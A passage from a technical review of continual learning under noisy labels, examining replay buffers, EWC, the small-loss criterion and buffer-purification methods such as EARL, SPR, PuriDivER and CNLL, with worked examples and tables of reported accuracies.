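For example, in the transition matrix for the camera that classifies cars, trucks and bicycles, annotators label 75% of cars and 30% of trucks as "car". If a picture has a 90% chance of being a truck and a 10% chance of being a car, annotators would call it a car with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.345. The label "car" therefore gets a weight of 0.10/0.345, or 0.29, and the label "truck" gets 1.40. If the probabilities are right, the weighted loss, averaged over the labels that annotators might give, equals the loss with correct labels.

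In practice the learner has to estimate those probabilities, and Luo and colleagues take the numerator from the network's prediction. This can backfire in continual learning, because replay may already have trained the network to predict "car" for the truck with probability 1. The weight of the wrong label then rises to 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the error counts for more than it would without correction.

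The theorem has two stated assumptions. The first, which is close to a definition, is that the data so far are a mixture of the earlier data and the newest data. The second is that the loss and the density ratio are both bounded. The density ratio is bounded only if some minimum share of every class has correct labels. Luo and colleagues argue that the loss is bounded because a network never gives any class a probability of exactly zero. For that to hold, the probabilities must also stay above some fixed positive number, which requires limits on the inputs and parameters.

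The proof also assumes that examples are drawn independently, which is not true of consecutive camera frames. Luo and colleagues leave class-incremental learning to future work, so the theorem does not formally cover a stream like Kim and colleagues', where each task adds new classes.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on error, which is too weak to support the paper's claim that it "reveals" three factors behind forgetting (label noise, distribution shift and selection bias). If every term in the bound is small, the error must be small, but a large term doesn't prove that the error is large, since the true error may be far below the bound. The bounded error also combines old and new data, so it can't distinguish forgetting an old task from failing to learn the latest one.

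Their experiments are better evidence about causes. Luo and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time on four datasets with 40% instance-dependent noise. Removing the density ratio reduced accuracy by 2.6 to 13.4 points, and this was the largest drop on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell more when reservoir sampling replaced the rule for choosing stored examples. These results also measure overall accuracy, so they show that each factor matters but don't isolate its effect on forgetting.

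### Are methods without a buffer also harmed?

Regularisation methods can preserve the effects of wrong labels even though they store no examples to replay, because the old parameters they protect were learned from noisy data.

Kim and colleagues' results for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) do little to explain why wrong labels speed up forgetting. On MNIST, EWC scored about 19% at every noise rate, no better than training with no protection against forgetting, so it had retained almost nothing for the noise to damage.

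Luo and colleagues tested a version of EWC for data streams on tasks where the image style changes but the classes stay the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with clean labels and then with 40% symmetric noise. "Digits" combines four collections of digit images, and "Yearbook" contains American school portraits from 1930 to 2013, labelled by gender.

| | Plain training | EWC | Random replay |
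|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 39.7 → 27.9 | 44.4 → 29.0 | 67.4 → 38.8 |
| Digits, easy to hard | 60.3 → 45.6 | 58.6 → 45.8 | 86.1 → 42.2 |
| Digits, hard to easy | 69.6 → 39.2 | 67.0 → 38.6 | 90.1 → 44.8 |
| Yearbook | 83.3 → 57.6 | 87.2 → 57.1 | 94.0 → 59.5 |
| Satellite images | 55.8 → 33.4 | 58.2 → 33.9 | 59.5 → 34.9 |

Noise reduced accuracy for all three approaches, including plain training, so much of the damage is unrelated to how a method protects old knowledge. Each method's advantage over plain training is a better measure of how noise affects that protection. On PACS, replay's advantage fell from 28 points to 11. On Digits in the easy-to-hard order, replay lost its 26-point advantage and finished slightly behind plain training, though the difference is within the variation between runs. EWC had little advantage without noise, and noise removed most of it. Replay lost more points than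 EWC but usually still finished ahead.

In *ErrorEraser*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025) put wrong labels only in the first CIFAR-10 task, to separate the effect of old errors from that of new ones. They tested a replay method and two methods without a buffer: EWC, and HAT, which reserves parts of the network for each task. Their plots show that the models forgot the first task faster when its labels had been noisy, and learned the later, clean tasks less well.

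They then measured forgetting at several noise rates. The learner made many passes over each task and was told which task each test image came from. The noise was asymmetric and affected only some classes. In CIFAR-10, for instance, they relabelled some trucks as cars and some cats as dogs, but left the labels of cars and dogs unchanged. A stated rate of 50% therefore means that at most about 20% of all labels were wrong.

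On MNIST at that rate, EWC's forgetting rose from 1.5 to 13.7 points. The CIFAR-10 results below include two more methods that store no examples. MAS protects the parameters that most affect the network's output, and LwF trains the network to keep giving its old answers, even on new images.

| | Forgetting, clean | 10% | 30% | 50% | Accuracy on earlier tasks, clean | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
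| EWC | 14.5 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 12.1 | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| MAS | 12.0 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 | 69.7 |
| LwF | 9.1 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 77.4 | 68.6 |

With 10% noise, all three methods forgot more. With heavier noise, the forgetting scores of EWC and MAS fell below their values with clean labels, although accuracy was lower. Cao and colleagues explain that the models had learned less, so they had less to forget. HAT is the most extreme case. With 10% noise, its forgetting dropped from 15.0 points to 0.03, but its accuracy was 51%, about what guessing between two classes would give.

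Not all of the results fit the pattern. On CIFAR-100, noise barely changed EWC's accuracy. On MNIST, MAS did far better with noisy labels than with clean ones (88% against 54%), so something probably went wrong in the clean runs.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies a specific weakness in EWC. After each task, the method estimates how important every parameter is. In the common version, the importance of parameter $\theta_p$ is

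$$F_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial\theta_p}\right)^2,$$

the average over the task's $N$ examples of the squared slope of the loss. The slope is steep when the network's prediction disagrees with the label. Suppose there are only two classes and the network is 99% sure that a picture shows a truck. The label "truck" leaves a discrepancy of 0.01, and the wrong label "car" leaves one of 0.99. After squaring, the wrong label can count almost 10,000 times as much, other things being equal. EWC then mostly protects the parameters that matter for mislabelled examples, and leaves the network freer to change the ones it uses to recognise ordinary trucks.

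Wiest's corrected version divides out this difference in scale, so each example counts about equally. Wiest predicts that corrupted examples with a high loss will dominate the standard importance estimates but not the corrected ones. The correction raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over standard EWC on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet classes. That gain doesn't measure how much of the harm from wrong labels the correction prevents.

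Wrong labels dominate EWC's importance estimates when the network has not memorised them. After enough passes over a task, the network may fit the wrong labels as closely as the correct ones, and the loss gradients for the wrong labels become small too. Wrong labels would then no longer dominate the estimates, but EWC would hold the parameters close to values that already encode the mistakes.

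## How can a learner tell a wrong label from a new or difficult example?

Suppose the wearable camera sends in a truck wrongly labelled "bicycle", a vintage fire engine correctly labelled "truck", and the first picture ever labelled "hydrant". The network gives each label a low probability, so all three pictures have a high loss. A good learner would ignore the "bicycle" label and learn from the fire engine and the hydrant, but it can't identify the wrong label from the loss alone.

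### The small-loss criterion

Most defences start from the *small-loss criterion*, the rule that examples the model fits easily early in training probably have correct labels. The rule relies on a finding about one-off training. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise.

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, turned the criterion into a probability, also for one-off training. After a few passes over the data, correct labels mostly have low losses and wrong labels mostly have high ones. They fit two bell curves to the losses, a *two-component Gaussian mixture*. If the low-loss curve has share $\pi_1$, mean $\mu_1$ and spread $\sigma_1$, and the high-loss curve has $\pi_2$, $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$, the probability that an example with loss $\ell$ has a correct label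 is

$$w(\ell)=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of the curve at $\ell$.

In an invented example, the low-loss curve accounts for 80% of the images, with mean 0.4 and spread 0.3, and the high-loss curve accounts for the other 20%, with mean 2.4 and spread 0.8.

| Picture and label | Network's probability for the label | Loss | Probability that the label is correct |
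|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck, "truck" | 67% | 0.4 | over 99% |
| Truck half hidden by a van, "truck" | 37% | 1.0 | 87% |
| Vintage fire engine, "truck" | 27% | 1.3 | 23% |
| Truck, "bicycle" | 9% | 2.4 | under 1% |
| First hydrant, "hydrant" | 2% | 3.9 | under 1% |

*DivideMix* normally keeps labels that score at least 50% and treats the other images as unlabelled, so here it would drop the correct labels of the fire engine and the hydrant. The network might later predict "truck" for the fire engine, but it can't predict "hydrant" until it has learned that class.

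Li, Socher and Hoi addressed two other weaknesses. A network that selects its own training data tends to reinforce its mistakes, because a wrong label that slips through gets a lower loss each time the network trains on it. They therefore trained two networks, each of which selected data for the other. Asymmetric noise was harder to handle, because with 40% of it on CIFAR-10, the network fitted the wrong labels within the first ten passes through the data and most losses fell close to zero. They had to penalise confident predictions to spread the losses out again.

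### Why the criterion weakens in sequential training

Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2026), in *EARL*, split CIFAR-10 into tasks for continual learning, gave 40% of the training images wrong labels, and measured the gap in loss between correctly and wrongly labelled images during the second task. Among new images, the gap peaked after the first few passes and then shrank. Among images in the replay buffer, it stayed near zero because replay had already made the network memorise their labels.

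Wrong labels are also harder to detect when training starts from an already trained network. *May the Forgetting Be with You*, the 2024 paper that *EARL* extends, points out that a network with earlier knowledge adapts faster to each new task, so wrong labels stand out for less time.

Training on each example only once preserves the gap, but the network may learn too little. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, Millunzi and colleagues' network reached only 13.4% accuracy after one pass. Fifty passes improved accuracy but shrank the gap.

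### What a network forgets first

The remedy in *EARL* looks at how quickly the network forgets an example once training on it stops. It builds on one-off training experiments by Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They divided a dataset at random into halves A and B, trained a network on A until it fitted every label, and then continued on B alone. An example's *second-split forgetting time* is the first pass over B after which the network never again predicts the example's given label:

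$$\text{ssft}_i=\min\{t^*:\hat y_i^{\,t}\neq y_i\ \text{ for all } t\ge t^*\}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the label that example $i$ carries, right or wrong, and $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the prediction after $t$ passes over B.

They tested mislabelled, rare and complex examples separately. To test complexity, they mixed handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder to learn. To test rarity, they grouped CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes whose subclasses had between 32 and 500 images each.

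| Kind of example | Learning on A | Forgetting on B |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Often slow | Fast |
| Rare | Slow | Slow |
| Complex | Slow | Rare or never |

When 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, ranking the images by forgetting time identified the mislabelled ones with an AUC of 0.94. This means that a random mislabelled image ranked ahead of a random correctly labelled one 94% of the time. Measures based only on training on A had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.90.

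Their theory explains the difference for linear models with more parameters than examples. A truck labelled "bicycle" shares its features with the many ordinary trucks in B, so every update on those trucks weakens the model's memory of the wrong label. Few examples in B share the features of a vintage fire engine, so training on B barely changes what the model learned from it. After very long training on B the model forgets rare examples too, so the test works only during an intermediate period of that training.

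Networks also forget some correctly labelled images early. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the first images it forgot included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds, because it had been relying on the background.

In this theory, B contains the same classes as A, but a class-incremental learner's next task might contain only street furniture, with no trucks to correct the truck labelled "bicycle". The theory therefore doesn't cover stored images from earlier tasks, but *May the Forgetting Be with You* reports the same pattern for them in an experiment. While a network learned the second CIFAR-10 task without replay, its loss rose sharply on mislabelled images from the first task and stayed low on correctly labelled ones.

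### How EARL uses forgetting

*EARL* uses alternate replay, which the 2026 paper renames *amnesic replay*. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Save the network's parameters.
2. Train for one pass on the new task alone, without replay, so that losses on wrong labels rise.
3. During that pass, update the buffer. Only the quarter of each new batch with the lowest loss can enter.
4. Restore the saved parameters and train for one pass with replay, leaving the buffer unchanged.

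The entry rule compares images from the current task only with one another. This helps with new classes, since a hydrant is compared with other new street furniture and not with familiar trucks. The rule could still favor an easier class over a difficult one in the same task.

To make room, the method first chooses at random between the current task and the old ones, in proportion to their shares of the buffer. It then picks an image to delete, favouring those with a high score $s$:

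$$s(x)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,\ell(x,\tilde y) & \text{if } x \text{ is from the current task}\\ -\ell(x,\tilde y) & \text{if } x \text{ is from an earlier task.}\end{cases}$$

For the current task, a high loss counts as a sign of a wrong label ($\tilde y$ is the given label). For earlier tasks, the method assumes that it has already removed most errors and keeps high-loss images as the more varied and informative ones. A wrong label that survives its own task therefore gets extra protection afterwards. (An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the deletion rule the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

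Millunzi and colleagues added *EARL* to several replay methods. The table shows the final average accuracy (%) for one of them, ER-ACE, with a 2,000-image buffer. The first three rows use CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, and the last uses ANIMAL-10N, a dataset of ten easily confused kinds of animal. "Joint training" means training on all tasks together, with the same wrong labels and no defence against them.

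| Source of wrong labels | Noise rate | Replay alone | Replay with EARL | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 40% | 22.2 | 40.4 | 38.5 |
| Paid human workers | 40% | 34.7 | 38.5 | 47.7 |
| Labels predicted by CLIP | 35% | 39.3 | 41.0 | 55.2 |
| Web search | 8% | 37.3 | 38.7 | 57.4 |

The gain was 18 points with random errors and less than 4 with each of the realistic kinds. With 500 images in the buffer, the gains were about 15, 5, 3 and 2 points. With artificial confusion between similar classes at a rate of 40%, the gain was in between, as accuracy rose from 20.9% to 30.3%.

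Their measurements of forgetting times suggest why. When they repeated the two-halves procedure on CIFAR-100, networks forgot random wrong labels after about 16 passes and CLIP's wrong labels after about 39. CLIP probably makes the same mistake on similar pictures, so the second half reinforces many of the errors from the first. *EARL* suspends replay for only one pass at a time, which may be too short to reveal such errors.

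For human errors, suspending replay made little difference by itself. With the same buffer rules, ordinary replay scored 38.0% and amnesic replay scored 38.8%. With the smaller buffer, the scores were 29.8% and 31.3%.

Much of the benefit under random noise came from the strict entry rule. With 40% noise, amnesic replay that admitted every new image had a buffer purity of 65% and an accuracy of 27.0%. Admitting only the lowest-loss quarter of each batch raised purity to 98% and accuracy to 40.4%. Replacing the fixed cut-off with a Gaussian mixture gave 73% purity and 32.4% accuracy. But the best cut-off depends on the noise rate, which a deployed learner may not know. At 60% noise, accuracy was 30.7% when a tenth of each batch was admitted and 26.3% when a quarter was.

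*EARL* also improved results with pre-trained networks and on text. On satellite images with 40% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 93.6%. On a sequence of six language-understanding tasks with the same share of wrong labels, it rose from 54.9% to 63.0%.

With clean labels, the method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 only slightly, from 50.1% to 49.8%. At 5% noise, it raised accuracy by only one point. It discards the parameter changes from half of the passes, must be told when a new task begins, and requires several passes over each task, so it doesn't suit a camera stream that the learner sees only once.

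### Do networks really learn correct labels first?

The small-loss criterion fails if a network fits wrong labels as early as correct ones. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, give a reason to expect a network to fit the correct labels rather than the wrong ones during its first pass through the data. They consider two classes, coded $+1$ and $-1$, and replace a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels with coin flips. As long as no example repeats, the coin flips average out to zero, so they shrink every prediction towards zero but don't push it towards the wrong class.

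Their formal result, that the loss measured on correct labels shrinks towards zero as the data grow, seems too strong. A flexible model in their setting would learn to output $(1-\gamma)$ times the correct answer, which leaves a squared-error loss of $\gamma^2/2$, although the predicted class would still be right. In later passes, examples repeat, so the averaging argument no longer applies, and test error can rise if the noise rate is above a threshold.

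Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that small language models trained from scratch followed the usual order, learning the general rule before memorizing the wrong labels. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. By about step 4,000, it predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their right answers. It began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000. A second model, trained on questions such as who is the crush of someone's mentor, behaved similarly.

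Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (so 100 + 50 gives 37). Their two-layer networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training. The gap was larger at lower noise rates and appeared with several training algorithms.

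| | Du and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ordinary addition, two-step questions | Mainly modular addition |
| Network | Transformers with 4 or 8 layers | Two layers |
| Wrong labels | Mainly 5% | Various rates, up to about 80% |
| When the rule appears | Before memorisation | Long after memorisation |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In ordinary addition, the leading digits of the two numbers already give a good guess at the first digit of the answer. In modular addition they don't, so a network at first has to memorise correct and wrong answers alike, and it doesn't learn the correct ones any sooner. Du and colleagues say that the order they found isn't universal and mention late rule-learning of this kind as a counterexample.

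Liu and Lu emphasise *full-batch* training, in which every update uses the entire training set. They explain the effect by saying that the wrong labels are the smaller group and that each one gets a larger push from the shared update. The same wrong labels push in the same direction at every step. In small batches, the wrong labels differ from one update to the next, so Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear.

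They also report the effect on MNIST's handwritten digits, but those results can be explained without memorisation. With 5% noise, after one update, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. A network that is right 2.9% of the time is wrong 97.1% of the time, and a randomly chosen wrong label will match one in nine of those errors, or 10.8% of all predictions. After the second update, the same calculation gives 6.0%, and they measured 6.5%. The evidence that the network learns wrong labels first therefore rests on the arithmetic tasks.

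An online learner that trains on small batches of new pictures is far from the full-batch setting. Replay from a very small buffer is closer to it, because the learner sees the same wrong labels repeatedly. The small-loss criterion could therefore fail early on replayed examples, even if it works on the incoming stream.

### Rubbish now, a real class later

Relabelling can't correct open-set noise, because the example's true class is not among the available labels. *EvidentialMix* (2020) dealt with open-set noise and ordinary wrong labels together in one-off training. Earlier work had usually treated only one kind or tested them separately.

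*Prototypes as Anchors* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem in online class-incremental learning. It distinguishes images whose true class will arrive in a later task from those whose true class never will. When an electric scooter is labelled "bicycle", the learner can't tell whether a later task will include an electric scooter class.

Their method judges an image by its position among other images. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the average for all stored images with a given label is that class's *prototype*. Cleaning the buffer then works as follows:

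1. Measure how close each stored image is to the prototype for its label, and use a Gaussian mixture on these similarities, instead of on losses, to decide which labels to trust.
2. For each remaining image, measure the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the buffer.
3. If that distance is small, assume that the image belongs to a known class and give it the label of the nearest prototype.
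4. If it is large, treat the image as unknown and discard it.

This is less likely than a loss threshold to flag a new class as mislabelled. The first image labelled "hydrant" forms its own prototype, so it isn't flagged merely because the network has never predicted "hydrant". The vintage fire engine may still be flagged, since it lies far from other trucks and could fail both tests.

One experiment removed 20 of CIFAR-100's classes from the list to be learned but kept their images in the stream, labelled as the other 80 classes. It also gave 20%, 40% or 60% of the remaining images random wrong labels. The method reached 36.6%, 32.8% and 29.7% accuracy respectively, 4 to 7 points above CNLL, the best earlier method tested. Without images from the 20 removed classes, its lead was only 1.5 to 3.3 points. On a 14-class part of WebVision, where the noise is real, it scored 57.4%, against 51.8%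 for the best earlier method.

These results suggest that the method copes better with unknown classes, though they don't show that discarding unfamiliar images is the reason. When Li, Zheng and colleagues removed the whole cleaning process, accuracy at the 20% setting fell by 11.2 points both with and without the unknown classes. They didn't test the discarding step alone. They also warn that prototypes shift as the network learns new tasks, which makes the distances less reliable.

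Discarding is the right choice for a picture that will never be useful, but the learner could use the scooter picture if "scooter" becomes a class. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2025) try to recover such examples in *Using samples with label noise for robust continual learning*. Their method, SANU, estimates which set of labels a suspect image belongs to and then relabels it, and they report better performance on three continual-learning datasets. If the buffer is small, though, a scooter kept until its class arrives takes a place that a correctly labelled truck could have used.

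## Which methods keep the replay buffer clean, and how well do they work?

A stream usually contains more than enough correct labels to fill a small buffer. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even if 60% of the labels are wrong, 20,000 images are labelled correctly, and a buffer might hold only 500. But an online learner has to pick them out a few hundred at a time, using a network that has only partly learned the classes.

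### Why standard noisy-label methods fail on small buffers

Kim and colleagues tested two standard filters, AUM and INCV, on buffers of a few hundred images. AUM tracks how much higher the network scores each given label than the alternatives during training, and INCV trains on part of the data to check the labels of the rest. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, AUM reduced the noise rate by a relative 11.7% and INCV by 9.3%, which left more than half of the stored labels wrong.

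Bang and colleagues instead tested ways of training on a noisy buffer. With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and a randomly filled buffer, ordinary training reached 28.7% accuracy. SELFIE, which corrects suspect labels, reached 28.8%. Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other, reached 30.5%, and DivideMix reached 35.1%. On WebVision, DivideMix lowered accuracy from 18.4% to 11.7%.

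They blame the shortage of data. SELFIE needs many examples to correct labels reliably, and DivideMix can be left with too few trusted images to learn from. Their CIFAR-100 buffer held 2,000 images, or 20 per class. At 60% noise, a randomly filled buffer of that size has about eight correct labels per class.

### Keeping the most typical images

Kim and colleagues' own method, Self-Purified Replay (SPR), avoids labels for most of its training. It works as follows:

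1. Collect incoming images in a *delayed buffer* until it is full.
2. Train an "expert" network on these images without their labels. The network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, and different features to different pictures.
3. Link all the images that share a label, weighting each link by how similar their features are. Score each image by its *centrality*, which is high if it resembles other central images.
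4. Use a mixture of two curves to turn the centralities into probabilities that the labels are correct.
5. Move images into the *purified buffer* according to those probabilities. When it overflows, remove the images least likely to have correct labels.
6. Train a "base" network on both buffers, again without labels, and then empty the delayed buffer.
7. To classify images, copy the base network and train the copy on the purified buffer, this time with labels.

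If $a_{vu}$ is the similarity between images $v$ and $u$, the centralities $c$ satisfy

$$c_v=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_u a_{vu}\,c_u,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest number for which the equations have a solution other than zero. Suppose that three trucks and one bicycle all carry the label "truck". Each truck has a similarity of 0.8 to the other trucks and 0.1 to the bicycle. If the trucks' centrality is set to 1, the bicycle's is 0.19.

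A few wrong labels still get high centralities, so the method draws five random versions of the network, keeping each link with a probability equal to its similarity, and averages the results. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, this cut the noise by 54% instead of 38%, leaving about 27% of the stored labels wrong.

The table shows final accuracy in per cent. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have symmetric noise, and WebVision has its natural noise. "Filter only" trains a new network on the purified buffer, and "label-free replay only" fills the buffer at random.

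| | MNIST 20% | MNIST 40% | MNIST 60% | CIFAR-10 20% | CIFAR-10 40% | CIFAR-10 60% | WebVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 19.3 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 17.0 | 11.9 |
| Plain replay | 58.6 | 41.8 | 27.2 | 19.6 | 18.5 | 16.8 | 19.3 |
| Filter only | 80.1 | 79.0 | 77.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Label-free replay only | 81.5 | 69.2 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 22.4 | 48.0 |
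| Full method | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

On MNIST, SPR lost less than one point as the noise rose from 20% to 60%. On CIFAR-10, plain replay scored within about a point of training with no remedy for forgetting at every noise rate. It retained little from old tasks for the noise to damage, so SPR's lead over it is weak evidence of robustness to noise.

GDumb is a more useful comparison on CIFAR-10. It keeps a class-balanced buffer and trains a new network on it before testing. Its published accuracy with clean labels is 45.8%, and Kim and colleagues measured 29.2%, 22.0% and 16.2% as the noise increased. SPR scored 44.3% with clean labels and 40.0% at the highest noise rate, which is good evidence that it resists symmetric noise.

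### When the filter removes useful images

On WebVision, label-free replay did better with a randomly filled buffer (48.0%) than with a filtered one (40.0%). The filter relies on the correct images of a class forming its largest cluster. That works for frogs, but a picture labelled "spiral" might show a staircase, a notebook or a galaxy. Kim and colleagues give accuracy for four of the 14 classes:

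| | Random buffer | Filtered buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 46.4 | 26.8 |
| Spiral | 23.2 | 9.0 |
| ATM | 52.8 | 54.0 |
| Frog | 52.4 | 55.0 |

They attribute the result to abstract classes such as "cinema" and "spiral". If every class counts equally, though, those two account for only about 2.4 of the 8 points lost. The filter must also have harmed several of the ten classes that they don't list.

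Filtering slightly lowers accuracy when the labels are already clean. In that case, it reduced the accuracy of label-free replay from 88.9% to 85.5% on MNIST and from 47.4% to 44.3% on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues suggest that the purified buffer holds a less varied set of examples from each class.

SPR is also slow. On CIFAR-10, the delayed buffer fills 100 times, and the published settings for each fill are 4,000 passes of expert training and 3,000 of base training. That comes to about 500 million image presentations, equivalent to 10,000 passes over the dataset. Although the learner receives each image only once, it couldn't keep up with a fast stream, and Bang and colleagues judge it too slow for online use.

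### Purity against diversity

PuriDivER, Bang and colleagues' method, tries to keep examples that are both correctly labelled and varied. It adds each new example to the buffer and then deletes the one with the highest score

$$S(x,\tilde y)=(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,\tilde y)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_{\tilde y}|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal M_{\tilde y}}\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

The first part is the loss, which tends to be high for wrong labels. The second is the example's average similarity to the stored examples with the same label, $\mathcal M_{\tilde y}$. This similarity is high for images that add little variety. The features $f$ are those that count more towards the given label than towards the average class.

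The balance $\alpha$ depends on the average loss $\bar\ell$ of the latest batch:

$$\alpha=0.5\cdot\min(1/\bar\ell,\,1).$$

A high loss suggests noisy or difficult data, so the method gives more weight to purity. For example, if the average loss is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.25. The table gives scores for three invented pictures labelled "truck" at that value of $\alpha$ and at a much higher one.

| What the picture shows | Loss | Similarity | Score at α = 0.25 | Score at α = 0.9 |
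|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Vintage fire engine | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| Car | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.85 | 0.42 |

At $\alpha=0.25$, the car scores 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.85, so the method deletes it and keeps the fire engine. At $\alpha=0.9$, it deletes the ordinary truck and keeps the mislabeled example.

PuriDivER caps $\alpha$, the weight on diversity, at 0.5, so diversity plays a minor role. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, diversity can reverse the order of two examples only when their losses differ by less than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.33 at $\alpha=0.25$.

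Bang and colleagues tested what happens when $\alpha$ is fixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent under symmetric noise.

| Fixed α | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 60% noise | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | CIFAR-100, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4 | 51.6 | 36.1 | 28.1 |
| 0.3 | 58.1 | 52.6 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 60.5 | 47.1 | 37.0 | 23.0 |
| 0.6 | 29.5 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 13.5 |
| 1.0 | 26.1 | 19.3 | 15.2 | 7.2 |

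Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raised accuracy by one to three points at 20% noise and lowered it by about five at 60%. Above 0.5, accuracy collapsed. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the buffer's purity fell from over 95% at $\alpha=0.5$ to below 50% at 0.6, compared with about 80% for random selection. Mislabelled images look different from the rest of their supposed class, so a rule that favours variety is more likely to select them.

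The adaptive balance did about as well as the best fixed value. It was better in five of the ten combinations of dataset and noise, and worse in the other five. Its advantage is that setting it doesn't require knowing the noise rate.

PuriDivER also has its own way of training on the buffer. Before each pass, it divides the stored examples into three groups:

- Low-loss examples keep their labels.
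- High-loss examples for which the network makes a confident prediction get a blend of that prediction and the given label.
- The remaining examples lose their labels. The network only has to make the same prediction for a slightly altered copy of each picture and a heavily altered one.

The next table adds the two parts of the method one at a time, for symmetric noise. The experiments used blurry task boundaries.

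| | CIFAR-10 20% | CIFAR-10 40% | CIFAR-10 60% | CIFAR-100 20% | CIFAR-100 40% | CIFAR-100 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 54.5 | 39.2 | 28.7 | 29.4 | 19.3 | 10.5 |
| PuriDivER's selection | 61.8 | 55.4 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 26.8 | 18.6 |
| Selection and three-way training | 61.3 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 35.6 | 33.4 | 28.8 |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the choice of examples, but on CIFAR-100, with only 20 stored images per class, the three-way training contributed about as much. The gains over the best competing combination of methods were smaller on real web noise, at 2.7 percentage points on WebVision (25.8% against 23.1%) and 1.4 on Food-101N (13.4% against 12.0%).

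### A simpler rule does as well

*Data Stream Sampling with Fuzzy Task Boundaries and Noisy Labels* (Chen, 2024) drops both the similarity term and the three-way training. Its method, Noisy Test Debiasing, makes several altered copies of each picture and averages the loss over them. When the buffer is full, it finds the label with the most stored examples and deletes the example of that label with the highest average loss.

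Chen ran both methods on the same laptop, using Bang and colleagues' code and blurry setting.

| | PuriDivER | Noisy Test Debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20 / 40 / 60% | 60.6 / 57.8 / 52.0 | 59.8 / 59.7 / 50.9 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 20 / 40% | 61.2 / 49.4 | 60.1 / 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20 / 40 / 60% | 36.3 / 33.6 / 28.6 | 38.3 / 35.2 / 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 20 / 40% | 34.3 / 24.9 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
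| WebVision | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Food-101N | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| Training time, CIFAR-10 | 3.37 hours | 1.44 hours |
| Graphics memory while training on the buffer | 4,528 MiB | 834 MiB |

Many of the accuracy differences are within the variation between three runs, but the simpler method was at least as accurate as PuriDivER while using less than half the time and a fifth of the graphics memory. This weakens the case for an explicit diversity term. However, balancing the labels also preserves some variety, and Chen did not test the parts of the method separately.

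Chen also reports 100% purity for both methods on WebVision and Food-101N. That can't be right for datasets where about a fifth of the labels are wrong. The calculation probably treated every web label as correct, because most of the images have no verified label for comparison.

### Learning from rejected images

A learner can also keep suspect images and ignore only their labels, as *CNLL* (Karim, Khalid and colleagues, 2022) does. *CNLL* collects 500 images and trains the network on them briefly at a low learning rate, so that it doesn't memorise wrong labels. It then measures the squared difference between the network's predictions and the given labels, leaving out predictions for classes absent from the batch. Images with a below-average difference go into a clean buffer and the others into a noisy one. In the final training stage, the network learns from the clean images with their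 given labels and from the noisy ones with labels it predicts itself.

Using the average loss as the threshold avoids tuning, but it can't adapt fully to the noise rate. Some examples will always have an above-average loss, so the method rejects correct labels even when no labels are wrong.

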